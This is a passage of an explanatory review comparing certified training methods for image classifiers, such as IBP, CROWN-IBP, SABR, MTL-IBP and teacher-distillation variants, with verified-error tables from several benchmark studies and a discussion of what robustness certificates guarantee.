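Mao and colleagues prove a related result about width for a linear network that compresses d inputs into k values along random directions and then expands them again. If the data vary only along those k directions, every image passes through unchanged, but a box around it does not. When d is large, the box's true radius grows on average by a factor of about √(2k/π), and the radius computed by interval propagation grows by about 2k/π. For k = 100, these factors are about 8 and 64. A hidden layer as wide as the input can copy each value, and then neither radius grows.

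Extra width makes the intervals looser in random networks, but it helps once the weights are trained. Mao and colleagues trained seven-layer networks with IBP at between half and 16 times the standard width. As width increased, the share of training images that IBP could certify rose steadily, with diminishing gains, while tightness fell slowly. When they varied depth on CIFAR-10 at ε = 2/255, the certified share peaked at seven layers and then declined. Tightness fell up to seven layers and rose again in deeper networks, which Mao and colleagues interpret as a sign of stronger regularisation. Doubling the width lowered IBP's verified error on test images only slightly at 2/255, from 44.15% to 43.82%. At 8/255 the error rose slightly, from 65.83% to 66.02%, although Mao and colleagues state that width helped in every setting.

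They also prove a limited version of the claim that IBP training tightens the bounds. In a linear network, a small gradient step that reduces the extra loss caused by the intervals does not lower tightness. The proof assumes that tightness is the same for every input-output pair and that the true radius is much less sensitive to the weights than the interval radius. It also leaves out the gradient of the ordinary loss, which may point in another direction.

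Experiments with ReLU networks are consistent with the theorem. On CIFAR-10, the tightness of a three-layer network trained with IBP rose with ε until it reached 0.98. The next table compares several methods on a four-layer network. COLT uses no interval bounds, IBP-R uses them as a weak penalty, and SABR applies IBP to a smaller box that contains an attacked image.

| CIFAR-10, ε | Method | Tightness | Standard error | Verified error |
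|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2/255 | PGD | 0.001 | 18.8% | not reported |
| 2/255 | COLT | 0.009 | 21.6% | 39.3% |
| 2/255 | IBP-R | 0.033 | 21.8% | 38.0% |
| 2/255 | SABR | 0.182 | 24.4% | 42.3% |
| 2/255 | IBP | 0.803 | 37.0% | 48.7% |
| 8/255 | PGD | 0.007 | 30.7% | not reported |
| 8/255 | COLT | 0.057 | 48.3% | 73.3% |
| 8/255 | IBP-R | 0.124 | 48.6% | 72.1% |
| 8/255 | SABR | 0.950 | 51.8% | 68.8% |
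| 8/255 | IBP | 0.977 | 57.8% | 69.0% |

At both radii, networks with tighter interval bounds make more mistakes on clean images. At 8/255 they have lower verified errors in return, but at 2/255 the certified networks with the loosest bounds also have the lowest verified errors. A slow verifier can evidently certify many images even when the intervals are 30 or 100 times too wide. The methods differ in more than tightness, and the error rates for COLT and IBP-R come from earlier papers.

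Mao and colleagues give clearer evidence from a test within a single method, in which they varied the size of SABR's box on a seven-layer network at 2/255. With a full-size box, SABR is the same as IBP. Shrinking the box improved both standard and verified accuracy until its radius was about 40% of the full radius, by which point tightness was below 0.5. At 2/255, plain IBP therefore makes the network fit intervals more closely than certification requires.

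### The price on ImageNet

The drawbacks are largest on tasks with many classes. For ImageNet at 64 × 64 pixels and ε = 1/255, Gowal and colleagues trained a network with 1.8 million hidden units. The exact solver was too slow for a network this large, so they verified it with intervals alone.

*Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers* (De Palma, 2026) reports the best comparable recent result. Its method, CC-Dist, builds on CC-IBP, which mixes the margins under attack with their interval bounds. CC-Dist adds a penalty that pulls the network's last hidden layer towards that of a "teacher" network trained only on attacks. Melis and colleagues also use a teacher, in experiments on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and Tiny-ImageNet. The table uses PGD as the attack for the 2018 networks and AutoAttack, a standard collection of strong attacks, for the 2026 networks.

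| Year and training method | Standard error | Error under attack | Verified error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2018, ordinary | 48.84% | 100.00% | no useful bound |
| 2018, on attacks | 51.52% | 70.03% | no useful bound |
| 2018, IBP | 84.04% | 90.88% | 93.87% |
| 2026, on attacks (teacher) | 59.70% | 74.66% | 100% of 500 images |
| 2026, CC-IBP | 73.59% | 83.25% | 86.44% |
| 2026, CC-Dist | 71.38% | 81.65% | 85.88% |

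In 2018, adversarial training raised the standard error by less than three percentage points, while IBP raised it by 35. IBP certified 613 of 10,000 images. The IBP network misclassified 90.88% of the images under PGD, so even a perfect verifier could have certified at most 912, and loose verification was not the main reason for the low count. The adversarially trained network classified three times as many images correctly under PGD as the IBP network did, but nobody could prove a useful guarantee of its robustness.

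CC-Dist certifies 14.12% of images, more than twice as many as IBP did in 2018. De Palma's verifier is much stronger and runs for up to ten minutes per image, but this can't explain the whole improvement. The 2018 network's PGD error is higher than CC-Dist's verified error, so the newer network is actually more robust as well as easier to certify. Its standard error is also almost 13 points lower.

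Training a network for certification still lowers its accuracy a lot. In De Palma's direct comparison, one CC-Dist network has a standard error 12 points higher than its teacher, which has the same architecture. The corresponding gap in 2018, between IBP and training on attacks, was 33 points. The gap narrowed partly because the 2026 teacher makes more mistakes on clean images than the 2018 network trained on attacks.

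On CIFAR-10, the increase in standard error depends strongly on the radius. At 2/255, the standard error is 11.77% for the teacher and 18.45% for the CC-Dist network. At 8/255, the standard errors are 21.84% and 44.87%, although the errors under AutoAttack are only five points apart. The teacher did not significantly improve certified accuracy at this larger radius. De Palma suggests that ReLU networks may have fundamental limits there, since networks designed to restrict how quickly their outputs can change do better.

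### What the guarantee covers

An IBP certificate for a test image usually covers only the changes inside one ℓ∞ box. For an MNIST image with 784 pixels and ε = 0.1, the proof covers changing every pixel by 0.1, a change with a Euclidean length of 2.8, but not changing one pixel by 0.5, which has a length of only 0.5. The certificate also does not cover attacks that tamper with the training data.

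The proof of correctness also relies on the test image's known label. A deployed classifier has no such label, so a certificate can show only that its prediction stays the same throughout the box around the image it receives. Cullen, Montague and colleagues (2025) argue in *Position* that certified robustness does not yet imply model security, partly for this reason. They point out that a wrong prediction can have a certificate, that an image someone has already attacked can have one too, and that attackers who can see certificates learn where not to look for adversarial examples.

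A certificate guarantees that an attacker who stayed within the certified radius did not change the prediction. If the network's prediction for a received image is certified at radius ε, and the attacker changed no pixel of the original by more than ε, then the original lies inside the certified box and gets the same prediction. That prediction can still be wrong, but only if the network would also have misclassified the original. Cullen and colleagues accept that such an attacker cannot change the prediction, but they object that real attackers need not respect the limit and that the user cannot check whether they did.

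Cullen and colleagues argue that the only reliable and actionable information in current certification is the absence of a certificate. A missing certificate could be a useful warning on MNIST, where IBP networks can certify most clean images at moderate radii. On ImageNet it would probably raise too many false alarms to be useful, because even CC-Dist fails to prove about 86% of clean test images correct.

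The main argument for certificates is that they outlast the attacks known today. Gowal and colleagues note that stronger attackers have easily broken many defences designed against a particular attack. Cullen and colleagues acknowledge that certificates avoid this problem and that a partial improvement in security is still an improvement. But they expect the word "guarantee" to make users complacent and to produce "security theater". They support this with an analogy to privacy guarantees, not with evidence about people who use certified networks. Their case that certificates cover less than the name suggests is therefore stronger than their case that certificates may harm security.

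## How much of the difference between methods is tuning

Most published comparisons of certified training methods compare one network per method. That is not enough to rank the methods, because each has at least one setting, such as κ in IBP and CROWN-IBP, that trades accuracy on clean images for certified accuracy. If a researcher tunes a new method for certification and quotes results for an old one tuned for clean accuracy, the new method will look better at certification regardless of its merits. Quoted results also come from different training schedules and verifiers, and one used an extra loss that the original paper did not mention.

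In *CTBENCH* (2025), Mao, Balauca and Vechev retrained the main methods under common conditions. Kaulen and colleagues did the same in 2026 with a much wider search. Both studies include newer methods that train partly on intervals and partly on attacks.

### Successors that combine intervals with attacks

SABR (2023) applies IBP to a box smaller than the allowed region. It runs a PGD attack to find a high-loss point in the region and places a box of radius τε around it, moving the centre if necessary to keep the box inside the region. With τ = 1 this is plain IBP, and as τ approaches 0 it becomes adversarial training. A smaller box gives narrower intervals, but the worst point may lie outside it, so the loss is no longer an upper bound on the worst-case loss. The certificates remain valid because a verifier checks the finished network over the whole region. On CIFAR-10 at 2/255, SABR also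 multiplies the intervals at every ReLU by a constant below 1. Its new settings are τ, this constant, and the number and size of the attack's steps.

TAPS (2023) splits the network in two. It propagates intervals through the first part to get a box of possible hidden values, then uses a PGD attack to search the box for the values that do the most harm in the second part. The intervals make the box too large and the attack may miss its worst point, so the two errors partly cancel. TAPS is slow because it runs a separate attack for each class. On CIFAR-10 at 2/255, Mao and colleagues found that training took about nine times as long with TAPS as with IBP. A variant called STAPS starts from SABR's small box. Both methods require users to choose where to split the network, how to scale the gradients, and which attack settings to use.

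MTL-IBP (2024) trains on a weighted average of two losses,

L = (1 − α)·L_attack + α·L_IBP,

while its close relative CC-IBP averages the margins first and then computes a single cross-entropy. In the two-neuron network at ε = 0.4, the true smallest margin is 0.7 and the interval bound is −0.1. If the attack finds the true minimum and α = 0.5, MTL-IBP averages the losses 0.40 and 0.74 to get 0.57. CC-IBP averages the margins to 0.3, which gives a loss of 0.55. Both methods add α and the attack settings, including an attack radius that may be larger than the radius used for the intervals. The best α depends strongly on ε: Mao and colleagues chose 0.01 at 2/255 and 0.5 at 8/255.

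### One recipe for every method

CTBENCH is a code library and a set of results for six certified training methods and two kinds of adversarial training. All of them train the seven-layer convolutional network that Shi and colleagues used, with batch normalisation before every ReLU. The certified methods also use Shi and colleagues' weight initialisation and ramp-up penalties. On CIFAR-10, training lasts 160 epochs at 2/255, including an 80-epoch ramp-up, and 240 epochs at 8/255, including a 120-epoch ramp-up.

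Mao and colleagues also corrected two faults in how earlier programs used batch normalisation. When a batch was too large for memory, the programs split it and normalised each part separately, which made the mean and standard deviation less reliable. The programs also used different statistics for the ordinary and robust losses within the same training step, so the two losses in effect belonged to slightly different networks.

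For each method, the researchers searched a small grid of settings. It covered the weight of an ℓ1 penalty, the share of the ordinary loss, ε_train in some cases, and some of the method's own settings. They aimed for the lowest verified error and treated better clean accuracy as a bonus. To verify the networks they used intervals and CROWN-IBP bounds first, then up to 1,000 seconds per image of MN-BaB, a verifier that splits unstable neurons into an "on" case and an "off" case and bounds each one. The table gives the published verified errors, followed by those in CTBENCH:

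| Method | MNIST, 0.3 | CIFAR-10, 2/255 | CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Tiny-ImageNet, 1/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IBP | 6.90% → 6.20% | 47.15% → 44.01% | 65.03% → 64.72% | 82.13% → 80.18% |
| CROWN-IBP | 7.02% → 6.10% | 46.03% → 42.89% | 66.62% → 67.41% | 82.07% → 77.86% |
| SABR | 6.60% → 6.32% | 37.16% → 36.39% | 64.87% → 64.66% | 79.54% → 79.04% |
| TAPS | 6.38% → 6.05% | 38.44% → 38.73% | 64.90% → 64.75% | 79.18% → 78.42% |
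| STAPS | 6.49% → 6.36% | 37.02% → 35.79% | 65.35% → 64.89% | 77.84% → 77.69% |
| MTL-IBP | 6.38% → 6.10% | 36.76% → 35.59% | 64.56% → 64.59% | 73.91% → 72.27% |

At the two large radii, most of the newer methods' lead over IBP disappears. IBP's gap to the best method shrinks from 0.52 to 0.15 percentage points (15 test images) on MNIST, and from 0.47 to 0.13 points on CIFAR-10 at 8/255. Even these differences are mostly chance. Over three random seeds at 8/255, verified error averaged 65.01% for IBP, 65.03% for SABR and 64.77% for MTL-IBP, with standard deviations between 0.2 and 0.6 points. CROWN-IBP did clearly worse at that radius, probably because CTBENCH uses loss fusion, which had also hurt it in Shi and colleagues' experiments.

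Most of the gap between methods at small radii remains after tuning. MTL-IBP's lead over IBP falls from 10.4 to 8.4 points on CIFAR-10 at 2/255, and from 8.2 to 7.9 on Tiny-ImageNet.

The six certified methods also succeed and fail on largely the same images. On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, all six networks were certifiably robust on 2,268 of the 10,000 test images, and none were on 5,206. Mao and colleagues would have expected counts of 18 and 766 if the networks had kept the same error rates but failed independently.

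### What comes from the verifier and what from the settings

Better training explains only part of the improvement in CTBENCH. For IBP at 2/255, the published verified error was 47.15%, computed with interval bounds alone. The new network has a verified error of 45.78% with the same bounds, so training accounts for about 1.4 points of the improvement and the stronger verifier for the other 1.8. For CROWN-IBP, the verifier accounts for 2.3 of the 3.1 points, and the new network has a higher error on clean images than the published one (32.40% against 28.48%).

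The verifier can even reverse the ranking. These are verified errors for four of the CTBENCH networks on CIFAR-10 at 2/255:

| Training method | Intervals alone | CROWN-IBP bounds | MN-BaB |
|---|---|---|---|
| IBP | 45.78% | 45.43% | 44.01% |
| CROWN-IBP | 50.08% | 45.14% | 42.89% |
| SABR | 87.88% | 55.21% | 36.39% |
| MTL-IBP | 99.38% | 76.69% | 35.59% |

MTL-IBP has the best result in the last column and the worst in the first. The newer methods are better at small radii only if the user has time to run slow verification.

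Small changes in ordinary settings also matter. Raising the weight of the ℓ1 penalty from 0.000001 to 0.000005 increased IBP's verified error at 2/255 from 44.01% to 45.89%, a larger change than many papers report for a new method. On MNIST at ε = 0.3, the published IBP settings gave a verified error of 6.82% in the new library, close to the published 6.90%, and further tuning lowered it to 6.20%, so nearly all the gain came from the settings. Mao and colleagues warn that the effect of tuning can't be cleanly separated from that of the corrections to batch normalisation, because some settings work only after those corrections.

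### Comparing fronts instead of single networks

CTBENCH still compares one network per method, chosen for low verified error. Kaulen and colleagues compare all the useful trade-offs between standard and verified error that each method can reach. One network dominates another if it is at least as good on both errors and better on one. The networks that no other network dominates form the Pareto front.

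Six networks from their search on CIFAR-10 at 2/255 show why this matters:

| Method | Standard error | Verified error |
|---|---|---|
| SABR | 16.90% | 39.97% |
| SABR | 18.04% | 35.89% |
| SABR | 20.10% | 35.51% |
| MTL-IBP | 18.46% | 37.18% |
| MTL-IBP | 20.13% | 35.46% |
| MTL-IBP | 20.90% | 35.39% |

The comparison between SABR and MTL-IBP depends on which networks are chosen. The last MTL-IBP network has a verified error 4.6 points lower than the first SABR network, but the SABR network at 18.04% is better on both measures than the MTL-IBP network at 18.46%. That MTL-IBP network is the only one in the table that another network beats on both measures. Among the other five, the networks with the fewest mistakes on clean images are SABR networks, and an MTL-IBP network has the lowest verified error, by about a tenth of a point.

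The researchers found these fronts with Bayesian optimisation, which fits statistical models that predict standard and certified accuracy from a network's settings. It then trains the configuration predicted to enlarge the area covered by the front the most, updates the models with the result, and repeats. Each search varied ten settings common to all methods, including the learning rate, the optimiser and the length of the ramp-up, as well as settings specific to the method.

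They ran three searches of 100 networks for each method on CIFAR-10 at both radii and on Tiny-ImageNet, and repeated the procedure on MNIST. Slow verification of every network would have taken too long, so the search used intervals, CROWN-IBP and CROWN. They then ran α,β-CROWN, a verifier that also splits neurons, only on the networks on the resulting fronts, with a limit of 1,000 seconds per image on CIFAR-10 and Tiny-ImageNet. Where a front contained several nearly identical networks, they verified only one of them.

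The search runs in CTRAIN, an open-source library of certified training methods. When Kaulen and colleagues trained with previously published settings in CTRAIN, they got results similar to the published ones, so the new code does not explain the improvements below. The table gives standard error followed by verified error. The researchers picked each retuned network from the front for its similarity to the CTBENCH result or its advantage over it:

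| Benchmark | Method | CTBENCH | Retuned |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | IBP | 32.51% / 44.01% | 30.82% / 44.01% |
| | CROWN-IBP | 32.40% / 42.89% | 23.67% / 39.06% |
| | SABR | 22.14% / 36.39% | 19.85% / 35.56% |
| | MTL-IBP | 21.18% / 35.59% | 20.13% / 35.46% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | IBP | 51.49% / 64.72% | 49.02% / 64.65% |
| | CROWN-IBP | 51.75% / 67.41% | 47.53% / 65.59% |
| | SABR | 47.29% / 64.66% | 43.94% / 65.74% |
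| | MTL-IBP | 45.72% / 64.59% | 45.82% / 64.73% |
| Tiny-ImageNet, 1/255 | IBP | 73.23% / 80.18% | 67.88% / 78.40% |
| | CROWN-IBP | 71.56% / 77.86% | 69.18% / 77.80% |
| | SABR | 69.42% / 79.04% | 57.90% / 72.58% |
| | MTL-IBP | 64.03% / 72.27% | 60.25% / 69.33% |

SABR on Tiny-ImageNet was the most under-tuned, with room to improve by 11.5 points in standard error and 6.5 in verified error. A likely reason is that CTBENCH, which mostly kept the published values of τ, used 0.4 here, whereas the automated search chose 0.001. For MTL-IBP, the search chose α = 0.001, while the smallest value in the CTBENCH grid was 0.01. At their lowest verified errors, the two methods are now 1.8 points apart on this dataset, compared with 6.8 in CTBENCH.

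At 8/255 the improvements are mostly in clean accuracy. IBP can now reach a verified error of 64.91% with a clean error of 47.41%, about two points higher than the clean error of a SABR network with nearly the same verified error. In CTBENCH, IBP's clean error was more than four points higher than SABR's. All four methods contribute to the combined front at this radius, and IBP and CROWN-IBP do best when clean accuracy has priority.

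### Whether CROWN-IBP still beats IBP

At a perturbation radius of 2/255, the CROWN-IBP network in the table has a standard error seven points lower than IBP's and a verified error five points lower.

At 8/255, CROWN-IBP no longer has the lead of three to four points that Zhang and colleagues measured. One IBP network has a clean error of 47.41% and a verified error of 64.91%. Both are lower than those of the retuned CROWN-IBP network in the table, and lower than those of the CROWN-IBP network with the lowest verified error, 65.22%. Where clean accuracy matters more, neither method is consistently ahead. All these networks use the starting weights and batch normalisation that Shi and colleagues proposed, which may already stabilise early training as CROWN-IBP once did.

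On Tiny-ImageNet, CROWN-IBP's lowest verified error is 0.4 points below IBP's, but its standard error is about a point higher. On MNIST, the search reached a lower verified error with IBP (6.00%) than with CROWN-IBP (6.75%). But CTBENCH had already reached 6.10% with CROWN-IBP, so this search apparently missed good settings, although its shorter time limit for verification may also explain some of the gap.

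The search results independently support the values that Zhang and colleagues chose without tuning for β, the weight of the tighter bound. In the selected networks, β stayed between 0.87 and 1 to the end of the ramp-up at 2/255, and fell to between 0 and 0.06 at 8/255. On Tiny-ImageNet, however, the best final values were between these ranges, at 0.63 to 0.75, so using either of the two standard choices would have missed them.

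### The settings that matter most

Kaulen and colleagues estimated how much of the variation in predicted accuracy each setting explains, and found that κ was important on every benchmark for IBP and CROWN-IBP. Shi and colleagues and CTBENCH had trained IBP without any ordinary loss after the start, which the search shows was the wrong choice for most trade-offs. The published tables sometimes list a final κ above the starting one, which the search does not allow, so the listed number is probably a factor that the program multiplies by the starting value. If so, κ falls only from 0.71 to 0.46 in the IBP network with the lowest verified error at 8/255.

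The most important settings were τ for SABR and α for MTL-IBP, which set the balance between intervals and attacks. The attack settings and the ratio of ε_train to ε_test also mattered. A simpler search, with MTL-IBP's other settings fixed at their published values, covered only 20 values of α. The automated search improved on the resulting front only at 2/255. The simpler search requires good published settings to start from.

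Some of the reported gains are overstated, because both studies tuned their settings on the same images they used for the final scores. When Kaulen and colleagues set aside a fifth of the training images for tuning instead, the fronts were worse for every method at 2/255 and mostly worse at 8/255. They conclude that earlier work substantially overestimated how well these networks generalise. If the networks trained on only the remaining four fifths of the images, the smaller training set may explain part of the drop.

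The search also trained each configuration only once, so a lucky run could put a configuration on the front. With three seeds per configuration, some of the selected networks dominated others, so the researchers ignore differences of up to half a point. The search also relied on quick verifiers, and their rankings of MTL-IBP networks at 2/255 had a correlation of only 0.33 with the slow verifiers' rankings. It may therefore have discarded networks that would have done well under slow verification.

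The computing time required limits who can repeat such a study. On CIFAR-10 at 2/255, the search for MTL-IBP took 237 hours and verifying the selected networks took another 1,315 hours, using one H100 GPU per experiment. Lowering the time limit from 1,000 to 100 seconds per image cut verification to about 208 hours and left the front almost unchanged.

### Learning from a robust teacher

Neither study covers the two distillation methods of 2026, which use an attack-trained teacher to guide a student network with the same architecture.

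De Palma's CC-Dist adds a penalty to the CC-IBP loss. For each neuron in the last hidden layer, it moves both ends of the student's interval towards the student's value on the attacked image, using the same α as CC-IBP. The penalty is the squared distance between the teacher's value on the clean image and the further end. The penalty's weight is a new setting, which De Palma fixed at 5 divided by the number of neurons in that layer.

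AD-CERT, by Melis and colleagues, changes the attack loss in MTL-IBP. The student learns to match its class probabilities on the attacked image to the teacher's probabilities on the clean image, instead of to the true label. The usual attack loss keeps falling as the margin grows, but this loss is lowest at a finite margin. If the teacher gives two classes probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, that margin is ln 9, about 2.2. AD-CERT keeps the weight α and adds no other weights, but the choice and training of the teacher become part of the tuning.

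The best evidence that a teacher helps comes from De Palma, who trained networks six times with and without one. On CIFAR-10 at 2/255, the average verified error fell from 36.49% to 35.57% and the standard error from 20.17% to 18.41%. At 8/255, only the standard error improved clearly, by one percentage point. On Tiny-ImageNet, the verified error fell from 73.55% to 72.39%.

Tuning can outweigh these gains. Melis and colleagues compared the two distillation methods with the same teacher, verifier and settings. At 2/255, AD-CERT had a verified error of 34.80% and CC-Dist one of 40.20%. But they used the settings chosen for AD-CERT, and CC-Dist's error had been 4.6 points lower in De Palma's experiments. Melis and colleagues acknowledge that more tuning of CC-Dist and its teacher could narrow the gap. Retuning SABR without a teacher also brought it within half a point of CC-Dist's averages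 at 2/255, with errors of 18.04% and 35.89%, though the SABR figures come from a single selected run.

### The lowest errors reported so far

The next table lists the lowest verified errors these four papers report for AD-CERT, MTL-IBP, CROWN-IBP and IBP, each from a single network. For CC-Dist, it lists De Palma's averages over six runs.

| Benchmark | Method | Standard error | Verified error | Verifier | Source |
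|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | AD-CERT | 20.79% | 34.80% | α,β-CROWN | Melis and colleagues, 2026 |
| | MTL-IBP | 20.90% | 35.39% | α,β-CROWN | Kaulen and colleagues, August 2026 |
| | CC-Dist | 18.41% | 35.57% | OVAL | De Palma, 2026 |
| | CROWN-IBP | 23.67% | 39.06% | α,β-CROWN | Kaulen and colleagues, August 2026 |
| | IBP | 30.82% | 44.01% | α,β-CROWN | Kaulen and colleagues, August 2026 |
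| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | AD-CERT | 46.31% | 64.16% | α,β-CROWN | Melis and colleagues, 2026 |
| | MTL-IBP | 48.13% | 64.26% | α,β-CROWN | Kaulen and colleagues, August 2026 |
| | IBP | 49.02% | 64.65% | α,β-CROWN | Kaulen and colleagues, August 2026 |
| | CC-Dist | 44.82% | 64.95% | OVAL | De Palma, 2026 |
| | CROWN-IBP | 50.27% | 65.22% | α,β-CROWN | Kaulen and colleagues, August 2026 |
| Tiny-ImageNet, 1/255 | MTL-IBP | 60.25% | 69.33% | α,β-CROWN | Kaulen and colleagues, August 2026 |
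| | AD-CERT | 59.94% | 71.81% | α,β-CROWN | Melis and colleagues, 2026 |
| | CC-Dist | 56.14% | 72.39% | OVAL | De Palma, 2026 |
| | CROWN-IBP | 69.18% | 77.80% | α,β-CROWN | Kaulen and colleagues, August 2026 |
| | IBP | 68.08% | 78.18% | α,β-CROWN | Kaulen and colleagues, August 2026 |

The choice between slow verifiers probably matters little here. When Mao and colleagues checked the same networks with MN-BaB and OVAL, the results differed on 15 of 10,000 images at 2/255 and on 9 at 8/255.

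On Tiny-ImageNet, a well-tuned MTL-IBP network has a lower verified error than either distillation method, although it was tuned using 300 trials scored on the test images. At 8/255, plain IBP is half a point behind the best method in the table. The lowest verified error that Melis and colleagues list at that radius is 59.61%, from SortNet, a network without ReLUs whose design limits how fast its outputs can change.
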